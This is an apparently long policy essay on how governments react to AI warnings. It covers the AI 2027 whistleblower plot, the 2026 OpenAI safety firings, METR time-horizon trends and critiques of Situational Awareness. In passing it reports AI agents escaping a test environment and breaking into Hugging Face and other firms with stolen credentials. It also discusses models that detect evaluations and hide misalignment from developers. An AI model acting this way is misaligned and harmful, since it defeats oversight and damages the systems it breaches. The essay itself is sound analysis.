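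The two senators who led that subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024, but that Congress ended without a House vote. After more than three years, a famous leak with sympathetic victims and support from both parties had got the bill through only one chamber. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, after Haugen had also testified to Parliament, but the government had published a draft before she went public.

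Snowden's leak led to a law faster. In June 2013 he revealed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, and Congress ended that program two years later with the USA Freedom Act. It helped that the program's legal authority was about to expire, so Congress had to vote. Congress faces no such deadline on advanced AI, and companies can keep building it if Congress does nothing. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that leaks are much more likely to get Congress to start working on a law than to get one passed.

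### A real insider's warning

The closest recent parallel to the whistleblower in *AI 2027* is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic after four months and gave up his equity. On 8 September 2026, he wrote on X that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed with him. He told people what AI developers believe but leaked no internal documents, so he gave them no new evidence about any particular model.

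*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Their proposals included a select committee, a compulsory "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence. But the House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders planned a vote on data centers rather than on AI safety. Many Democrats talked about what they would do in 2027 if they won a majority.

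The warning also failed to persuade some of the people it reached. One senior Democrat on a House committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. In a letter described by Stan (2026) in *‘Panic-inducing’*, Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, similarly accused Anthropic's chief executive of an "alarmist approach" shortly before the company sold shares to the public.

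Coxon did increase the pressure to pass existing bills. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley pressed for a vote on their bill to have the federal government assess AI systems. The senators argued in their letter that "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public websites had removed any lingering doubts. Those hacks had already happened, so a skeptical colleague would find them harder to dismiss than a forecast. House Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump still opposed quick regulation.

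Local politicians were quicker to call on Jacob Coxon. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the speaker of the city council had invited him to testify on 5 October, alongside representatives of the AI companies, while the council considered its own package of bills. A city can regulate some uses of AI but can do little about a race between national laboratories.

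### What the law offers a whistleblower

OpenBrain's whistleblower takes a bigger risk than Coxon by giving a newspaper a confidential memo about an unreleased model. Both scenarios' lead authors have faced such risks themselves. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, though he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk that year by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

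American law gave AI whistleblowers little protection as of August 2026. Sayidali and colleagues write that the United States has no single whistleblower law. The main federal act covers only government employees. Laws for private companies generally protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts. Building an AI that might deceive its makers isn't illegal, so a researcher who reports one may have no protection.

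California's SB 53 goes further by protecting employees of AI developers who warn of a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues prefer a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, which would protect anyone who warns of what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed a similar amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

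The main legal problem for OpenBrain's whistleblower would be leaking the memo to a newspaper. An AI takeover would easily exceed the threshold of danger in California's SB 53. But SB 53 protects reports to managers, the state's attorney general and federal authorities, and Grassley's bill has a similar list that includes Congress, and neither covers a leak to the press. By October 2027 in the story, OpenBrain's staff also need security clearances. If the government had classified the memo, the person who leaked it could go to prison.

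A researcher who wanted legal protection would therefore do better to take the memo to a congressional committee. In the *AI 2027* scenario, this would probably alert Congress without the public outcry that follows the leak, and the committee might keep the memo secret to avoid helping China. The law would therefore encourage a quieter and possibly less effective warning.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

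In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain dismisses AI safety sympathizers in case they become whistleblowers. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, though the company and the three disagree about why.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation. On 1 September, The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI then looked for the article's source.

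Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relies on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's security team then called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on Signal, an encrypted chat app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside OpenAI, partly through disappearing messages.

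According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't publish details. The company had some reason to be nervous, because a few weeks earlier the authorities had arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met.

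The three deny leaking to The Information or breaking the rules. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives each person's account. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Wang was told she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and she had asked IT to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three warned in a joint letter that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak and might give OpenAI an excuse to restrict outside auditors.

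An outsider can't settle this without seeing the messages. OpenAI is entitled to stop its staff from giving away model designs, and *Situational Awareness* criticizes the labs at length for failing to do so. But whoever is right, a researcher who worries about a model and has just watched the company inspect three colleagues' phones will think harder before calling a journalist. Security measures that stop spies also stop whistleblowers, so if governments take Aschenbrenner's advice about security, leaks of the kind *AI 2027* relies on should become rarer.

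Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, took up the case and wrote to OpenAI on 29 October with 11 sets of questions. They asked it to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they also complained that OpenAI had left out two employees' warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August. Months before the Hugging Face breach, the employees had told executives that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The lawmakers cited the New York Times for the executives' response.

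This supports the part of *AI 2027* in which Congress learns about safety problems from a newspaper. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is a little too strong, since journalists did find out about the warnings, though only after the breach. The lawmakers were also in the minority party and could ask questions but not issue subpoenas, whereas the fictional Congress issues them right away.

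### Would a memo about misalignment persuade anyone?

The memo in *AI 2027* is weaker than the Facebook documents in that its evidence is indirect. Facebook's researchers asked teenagers how they felt and wrote down the answers, whereas OpenBrain's researchers have to infer what Agent-4 wants from three kinds of evidence.

Besides the tests with added noise and the probes of Agent-4's internal activity, the team has experiments with "model organisms", AIs that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study them. These show that if Agent-4 were scheming, OpenBrain's training would not reliably remove the problem and its tests might miss it, but they don't show that Agent-4 is scheming. Skeptics at the company reply that probes and adversarial tests often give false alarms, and that Agent-4 can't do much harm in a secure data center with Agent-3 watching it.

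A legislator can't judge that argument from a news story, and the real Congress was divided over a much simpler warning from Coxon. People would mostly respond according to what they already believed. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless would see the memo as proof, while someone who thinks the danger is China would see it as inconclusive and helpful to Beijing. The fictional public is already suspicious of AI, which explains much of the backlash.

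A senator can be alarmed by the newspaper's evidence about bioweapons and office work without having any view about Agent-4's motives. In the story, some of the legislators who want to stop AI are worried about jobs. This makes the outcry more believable, but it also means Congress could respond with a jobs program or limits on biological information and leave Agent-4 running.

The memo is least persuasive to the people who can stop Agent-4. The Oversight Committee hears the researchers in person, along with the objections, and splits 6–4. Circumstantial evidence wouldn't necessarily put off security officials, who have decades of practice in judging and acting on incomplete intelligence about foreign enemies such as Russia and China. But they have almost no practice in judging an AI's intentions. They would also be weighing the evidence against a rival only two months behind, whose existence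 nobody doubts.

A leak could still help by forcing OpenBrain to let outsiders examine the model. The NSA could accept the encryption discoveries because experts could check them. Similarly, independent researchers with access to Agent-4 could repeat the noise tests and try new ones. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain doesn't prove that Agent-4 has been lying until it brings in dozens of outside researchers. By then the committee has already voted to slow down, on evidence that its members could reasonably have rejected.

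## Why might a capability jump fail to wake a government, or wake it too late?

In April 2026, the Treasury summoned the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, so it is hard to argue that a leap in AI would never get the United States government to act. A government could still fail to react to dangers that are harder to demonstrate than hacking. The evidence is much stronger that a government could react too late, after the most useful options are gone, because AI may advance a long way between a quick first reaction and an adequate one.

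### Covid as a practice run

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares doubts that even a real disaster would make governments behave sensibly. Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. He recalls advising people in early 2021 to do all they could to improve government policy on biological risks, as practice for AI. His test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more infectious or more deadly so they can study it.

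Soares argued that if governments wouldn't restrict gain-of-function research after an actual pandemic, they wouldn't coordinate on AI after a mere warning. He thought restricting the research should have been easy. Covid had just killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, governments often pay for the research themselves, and in his telling only a handful of scientists really wanted it. Yet advocates had achieved "approximately nothing." AI, by contrast, has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract.

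Soares considered the reply that safety-minded advisers were too junior in 2021 and would have more influence later. He had some sympathy for it, but asked why sensible people would have so much more influence in 2041. Readers offered counterexamples, including Y2K, asteroid tracking and the American program that helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons. One reader defended Soares, arguing that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

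His main example is now a better example of governments acting late than of never acting. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and some other countries, and to suspend other federal funding for it until stricter rules were ready. The order came from one country, more than five years after the pandemic began.

Soares has also sounded more hopeful. When the White House considered reviewing AI models the way drugs are reviewed, in May 2026, he wrote that "policy stances can turn on a dime", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. The White House backed away from the idea almost immediately, so a government's new interest in regulation can fade as quickly as it appeared.

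### The opposite mistake

The philosopher Stefan Schubert thinks people more often make the opposite mistake of assuming that others will fail to act against a disaster they can see coming. He calls this "sleepwalk bias" in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). His examples include Marx's expectation that ruling classes would do nothing to avert a revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and Y2K.

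Schubert suggests two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. The second is that people blur predictions with warnings, partly because "this will happen" gets more attention than "this will happen unless someone acts". A prediction of disaster can turn out false because it frightens people into preventing the disaster. *AI 2027* could work this way, since each official who reads it makes the uninformed government it describes slightly less likely.

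It is unclear how large the bias is. One of Schubert's readers pointed out that measuring it would require a representative sample of past warnings, which nobody seems to have collected. Others mentioned the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis as examples of sleepwalking. Schubert agreed that sleepwalking happens, and claimed only that people expect it more often than it occurs.

Schubert also lists conditions that make people more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster. They are more likely to do so when it arrives too fast, when they can't easily tell whether it will happen, or when voters have more pressing concerns. Conflicts between countries and problems that prove technically harder than expected also raise the risk. The worst of these conditions don't apply to hacking by AI, because people can test for it and fix what they find. But an AI that hides its aims from its developers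 meets almost all of them. Schubert listed AGI as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe.

### Models that officials never see

An AI company can use its best model for months before anyone outside knows about it. In *After Mythos*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino note that companies usually deploy their most advanced models internally before, or instead of, releasing them. The government's testing agreements appear to cover only models that companies intend to release. If a model speeds up AI research, its owner might gain more by keeping it secret than by selling access to it.

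Officials who watch only public releases may also misjudge the pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the public models alone are consistent with one step up at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. METR relied partly on those internal data when it estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers.

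Even so, the companies have revealed a good deal. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This was public, so an official who missed it can't blame secrecy. Companies disclose progress to impress investors, and they have the same reason as OpenBrain in *AI 2027* to tell the White House before it finds out some other way. Congress could also subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence, as Mowshowitz recommends.

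Voluntary disclosure depends on how the government treats companies that disclose. In a Lawfare article, *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on whatever they happen to hear about and overlook what developers conceal. If a company finds that its next model could help someone design a pathogen, its executives will remember how abruptly the government shut down Anthropic's models in June, and they might not tell anyone until they have a fix.

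The leading companies are so close in capability that secrecy seems more likely to delay a government's awakening by months than to prevent it. The delay matters more if the hidden model is already helping to build its successor.

### Smooth progress and tired listeners

Officials may also get used to AI improving. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, has risen without any obvious break. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results to find the agent's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the agent should succeed at it half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon may well finish a two-hour task in minutes.

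The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. No single point in that rise stands out the way Sputnik did, and an official who has heard "twice as good as last time" at six briefings in a row may stop listening.

Mythos was not far off the trend. METR estimated an early version's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55. Mowshowitz describes this as on trend, and the horizon at 80% reliability as modestly above it. Mythos still alarmed the Treasury, because steady improvement had carried it past a point that mattered to banks. Gradual progress can therefore cause a shock if it passes a point that someone with power cares about.

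A capability jump also needs a public event, such as a launch, to shock a government. Britain's AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts. Journalists had no launch to cover, because Anthropic had only improved an existing model.

Each alarm that passes without visible harm also makes the next one sound more like marketing. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and the investor Marc Andreessen dismiss most such warnings as the hypotheticals of "doomers". Yet Sacks conceded that the hacking risks from Mythos were "more on the real side". So skeptics make exceptions when outsiders can check the evidence.

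Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, points out that anyone who dismisses Mythos as hype is betting that AI won't keep improving, which has usually been a bad bet. That may persuade people who follow the technology, but it doesn't help an official decide which of this month's warnings to act on. A warning that rests on redacted evidence, like METR's about Anthropic, is the easiest to set aside.

### Automated research is harder to show

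Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, called the Mythos moment "really a cyber moment". Mowshowitz complains that officials treated hacking as a special case rather than the first of many dangerous abilities. Trump's June executive order covers only models with advanced hacking skills, which fits that complaint.

One reason is that automated AI research will alarm legislators only if they accept every step of the argument for an intelligence explosion, whereas they need no theory to be alarmed when they watch an AI empty a mock bank account.

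Specialists still disagree about those links. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought, but he was more cautious about whether an intelligence explosion would follow. The doubling in speed at Anthropic ruled out the strongest version of the view that a shortage of chips for experiments would slow research, but such a shortage could still slow it later. An official could read his analysis carefully and reasonably decide to wait for more data.

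Misalignment is even harder to demonstrate, because the model being tested may hide it. Rosen and Covino note that models increasingly show signs of detecting when they are being evaluated. A model may therefore behave well in a test because it has detected the test rather than because it is safe.

A decent reply is that a government can build institutions to deal with hacking and then use them for other things. Rosen and Covino want the government's AI testing center, CAISI, to also examine loss of control and automated AI research. They ask for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which Mowshowitz calls a $15 million pilot program. Testers who already have access to a model could run further tests with little political difficulty. But somebody has to ask for those tests, and the officials who pushed hardest in 2026 were worried about payments.

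### When the evidence stays ambiguous

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that the world has already wasted several warning shots because even experts disagreed about what was happening. She did treat ChatGPT as a warning shot, but largely because she had already spent years thinking about what such a system would mean.

A reader of Elmore's essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern on the Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Gwern wrote that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so someone can always call it a minor bug that engineers will fix.

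Even people who measure AI professionally struggle to interpret new results. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By November the longest horizon for a public model was 27 hours, fairly close to her original guess, although METR was by then using harder tasks. If an official had asked in March whether to be alarmed, an honest answer would have been hard to act on.

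Governments could avoid some of these failures by deciding in advance which capability gains require action. Rosen and Covino suggest that intelligence officials draw up measurable indicators and tie each to a response, such as stronger export controls or more spending on automated defenses. For example, a rule could require officials to report any model with a time horizon above 100 hours to the President within a week, so that nobody would have to win an argument about superintelligence first. But the measurements can become unreliable just when officials need them. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it had to add harder tasks before it could say much more.

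### What a delay costs

We can estimate how much AI improves while a government delays. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, found time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/3.6) during a delay of *d* months. The last column uses the slower pace of 2019 to 2025, about seven months per doubling according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

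| Delay | Where it comes from | Growth in task length | 27 hours becomes | Growth at the older pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | Mythos announcement to executive order | 1.4 times | 38 hours | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | Sputnik to a new defense agency | 2.2 times | 58 hours | 1.5 times |
| 12 months | A round number | 10 times | 270 hours | 3.3 times |
| 26 months | Einstein's letter to Roosevelt's approval | 150 times | 4,000 hours | 13 times |

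The response to Mythos looks quick on this scale. A year's delay would take the horizon from a few working days to about seven working weeks, and a delay of 26 months, as with the atomic bomb, would take it to roughly two working years. A president who moved at Roosevelt's speed would be approving a response to a technology that had become far more capable since the first warning.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's progress multiplier rises from 3 to 50 in the eight months between the February briefing and the Oversight Committee. The multiplier measures the speed of research, not the difficulty of the tasks AI can do, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the table. Overall progress, which also depends on computing power, goes from about twice its usual speed to about 25 times. As progress speeds up, more happens during each month of delay. A month of hesitation in October allows roughly as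 much progress as a year would at February's pace.

This arithmetic leaves out a good deal, starting with the uncertainty in the pace. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% however he treated the uncertainty in the human times. But even a 10% error in a doubling time of 3.6 months would put the growth over 26 months anywhere between about 95 and 260 times. The horizons were much less certain, and plausible errors could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

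Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody has data on how hard the step from 270 hours to 2,700 would be.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer. AI models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents inside OpenAI complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and fail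 about three-quarters of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the company's models.

Naam (2026) emphasizes this gap the most, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, Naam calculates that the time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the table exaggerates how much is lost to delay in everyday research. The objection is weaker for hacking, because an attacker can run a model a hundred times and needs only one success.

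Task length also doesn't measure danger. A model could learn to do something catastrophic within a single doubling of task length, or go through three doublings without becoming much more dangerous. Meanwhile, others will act while the government deliberates. Mozilla was already using Mythos to repair Firefox before Trump signed anything, and defenders will have models that can complete longer tasks too.

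These corrections cast doubt on the size of the numbers but not on their direction. Even at the older pace, a government that responded as slowly as the US did to Einstein's letter would face models able to do tasks 13 times longer than at the start.

### Too late for what?

Whether a government wakes too late depends on how long its remedy takes. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that Mythos was in some ways an easy case, because software companies may have needed only a few weeks' head start to make repairs. They expect later alarms to be much harder to handle on the spot, and they single out three.

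- **Biological weapons.** The defenses include vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment, systems for spotting new pathogens and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Most of them take a long time to set up.
- **Open models.** Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can strip out its safeguards, and the government can't recall it.
- **A shortage of chips.** If the military needs more computing power than it can get, the decisions that caused this, such as selling chips abroad, will be months or years old.

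The problem is clearest for biological defenses. If they take two years to build and the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, officials have to start when that length is only about a hundredth of what it will be when the defenses are ready. The models may look harmless at that point, and a demonstration frightening enough to convince a skeptical cabinet would probably come too late to be much use. Some of the preparation would also help against natural epidemics, so a government could justify it without settling any argument about AI. But one of Soares's readers recalled that Congress dropped a $30 billion plan for pandemic preparedness after Covid.

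Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to hire more people and work out how to test open models before a dangerous one appears. They don't think the government should wait for legislation, which they considered unlikely in 2026. If CAISI doesn't prepare, they expect officials to choose between a crackdown and doing nothing.

Governments have even less time to respond when the danger is losing control of an AI system. In *AI 2027*, the last realistic chance to keep control comes about two months after the Oversight Committee first meets. An agency created as quickly as the one that followed Sputnik would open two months after that chance had passed.

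## What does an alarmed government choose to do?

In *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, an alarmed American government puts staying ahead of China and stopping it from stealing American AI before making sure the AI is safe. The real government's response in 2026 was milder and less consistent. It restricted particular models, asked AI companies to police themselves, and opened talks with Beijing while insisting that America must keep its lead.

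### Why racing comes first

Aschenbrenner does want some caution. He hopes The Project will give the United States a comfortable lead, and that it could use part of this lead to make superintelligence safe. This caution depends on being well ahead, since a lead of a month or two would leave little time for safety work. Officials in *AI 2027* have similar priorities, and even in the slowdown ending, the President is racing again within months.

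Whether alarm leads to racing depends partly on what caused it, because each trigger gives officials something different to fear.

| What alarms officials | What they come to fear | Response it invites | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's progress or spying | The rival | Build faster and guard secrets | The hydrogen bomb decision of 1950 |
| A dangerous skill in an American model | Whoever might get hold of the model | Restrict access and repair defenses | Mythos and Fable 5 in 2026 |
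| Signs that an AI is working against its developer | The AI, and the company running it | Outside oversight, perhaps a pause | The fictional memo about Agent-4 |
| Harm to the public | The industry | Liability, strict rules, perhaps a ban | The Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez |

What alarms a government only loosely predicts how it responds, because officials who fear a rival can treat almost any news about AI as a reason to beat that rival. In one ending of AI 2027, the evidence about Agent-4 ought to favor caution, but the committee votes to carry on because DeepCent is only two months behind.

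In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander predicts "intense pressure for government to step in" once AI masters cyberwarfare. He thinks AI hacking would weaken the case for a pause, because Americans wouldn't want China's automated hackers to get ahead of theirs. He doesn't expect full nationalization, and compares the AI companies' future to that of uranium miners, presumably because governments watch such businesses closely.

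Hacking did get the government involved, and the companies did stay private. But by September 2026, 55% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). By then OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their own AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, which gave people a reason to worry about AI that had little to do with China.

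### The charge that the essay helps cause the race

Six weeks after *Situational Awareness* appeared, *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) accused it of making "the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely to happen". The argument relies on securitization theory, from international relations. In this theory, an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience accepts that description. Governments can then take measures that people would normally reject.

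The deadlier of two harms isn't always the one that counts as a security threat. Deogin gives the example of a coal power plant near a border whose smoke kills ten people a year in the neighboring country. Nobody would expect the neighbor to bomb the plant, but if a missile from the same place killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a real possibility.

Which remedy seems obvious depends on how people describe the threat from AI. If AI endangers the United States because China might get it first, the obvious remedy is to beat China, but if it endangers everyone, the obvious remedy is for all countries to hold back. The political scientist Nathan Sears compared these two ways of describing a threat in a 2023 doctoral thesis, using ten issues that ranged from atomic energy to biodiversity loss. In Deogin's summary, the great powers mostly failed to deal with a danger when they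 saw it as a national contest. They did better on biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer, where the view that the danger was shared at least partly prevailed.

One of the failures was the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union wouldn't stop trying to build a bomb while the United States still had bombs.

Deogin counts 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity". The word "existential" appears seven times, but only one use clearly refers to the danger that AI poses to humanity, while three refer to a race with China. Word counts are crude evidence, but few readers would dispute that the essay gives more space to the danger from China than to the danger from AI itself.

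The critique also describes what could go wrong once officials think this way. They may believe they are in a race when they aren't, as American officials did when they feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union in the late 1950s. They may also refuse to give up some of their lead to work on safety, because an agency that thinks national survival depends on being ahead will want to get further ahead. Finally, Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome even nuclear deterrence. If Chinese leaders agreed, they would have a reason to attack before the United States finished building it. The last argument is the most worrying because it relies only on premises Aschenbrenner accepts.

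Another of Deogin's arguments has held up badly: if AGI requires trillions of dollars that only a frightened Congress would provide, then not frightening Congress would delay AGI by years. Companies have raised enormous sums for data centers on their own, and AI has sped up without The Project.

Sears's cases also give the critique only limited support. They show that nationalist framing and failure to cooperate often go together, but great-power rivalry could cause both. The United States and the Soviet Union had plenty of reasons to distrust each other in 1946, whatever words their officials used, so different wording might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The ozone hole was an easier problem, since a small number of companies made the harmful chemicals and could switch to substitutes.

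### Is a forecast exempt from this criticism?

Situational Awareness predicts a government project, and Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, but the essay also says that America must lead. Its summary of the chapter on China, as listed by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), is almost a textbook example of securitization, warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

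A sincere forecast can also change events. If a respected analyst predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure, even if the analyst wanted the bank to survive. The effect depends on who believes the forecast and how they respond.

His better defense is that officials would have seen AI as a contest with China without his help. In November 2024, five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. It also wanted multiyear contracts for AI and cloud companies. The timing fits Deogin's argument, but Congress had created the commission in 2000 to study the security risks of trade with China, so its members hardly needed the essay to make them worry about China.

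The defense works better for *AI 2027*, which describes itself as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and depicts a race that ends in human extinction. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that the team later called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with several companies in several countries advancing slowly. Co-author Thomas Larsen spoke of spreading the development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. A reader could still take from the scenario only that China is two months behind, but would have to ignore much of the plot.

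*Situational Awareness* can't be defended as only a prediction, because it plainly recommends much of what it predicts. The critique is right that this recommendation is dangerous, but it overstates one essay's influence on governments that already distrusted each other.

### The nearest things to The Project

Congress did not set up the program the commission wanted. The closest the administration came was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It directs the Department of Energy's national laboratories to use AI to speed up scientific research. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, but it leaves the race to build AGI to private companies.

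Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the predictions in *Situational Awareness* against events up to 21 May 2026 and found a sharp split. Most of the technical forecasts had come true or were on course. On the GPQA science questions, for example, the best score had reached 94.3%. Aschenbrenner was also early to predict that electricity would limit data center construction and that companies would turn to natural gas.

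The political forecasts did much worse. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and America's allies had not formed a coalition to build AGI. In some respects Washington had gone the opposite way. Dubach points out that the administration scrapped a rule limiting AI chip exports in May 2025, and that in December Trump said Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Aschenbrenner had argued against building AI in the Gulf, asking, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" But by November 2025 the administration had authorized 70,000 of Nvidia's best chips for companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

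This verdict is provisional, as Dubach acknowledges, since Aschenbrenner's forecast for The Project runs to 2028. It also doesn't cover the government forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models a few weeks later. Those controls were strict, but they make the overall policy look stranger, because within seven months the United States both made it easier for China to buy AI chips and briefly barred foreigners from using an American company's newest models. A government preparing for a race to superintelligence would presumably care at least as much about the chips as about the models.

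A looser version of the prediction has partly come true. Aschenbrenner told Dwarkesh Patel that defense contracting would count, and the AI companies have signed defense contracts. Anthropic's Claude also became the first AI model approved for classified networks. But the Pentagon buys software from many companies without intending to run their work.

Dubach also questions whether a Manhattan Project for AI could work. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard, but anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them endlessly, and researchers elsewhere can rediscover the methods. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that open models, which anyone can download, lag the best closed ones by six to nine months. If that is right, a fortified national lab would gain a lead of months.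 Officials would think that lead worth trillions of dollars only if they believed in an intelligence explosion.

Congress has been more eager than the White House to keep technology from China. In early December 2026, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over the diversion of the company's chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang denied knowing about the diversion, which made the lawmakers angrier, and predicts more hearings and subpoenas in 2027. Stopping chip smuggling is a much more familiar task for legislators than judging whether a model is misaligned.

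### The companies promise to police themselves

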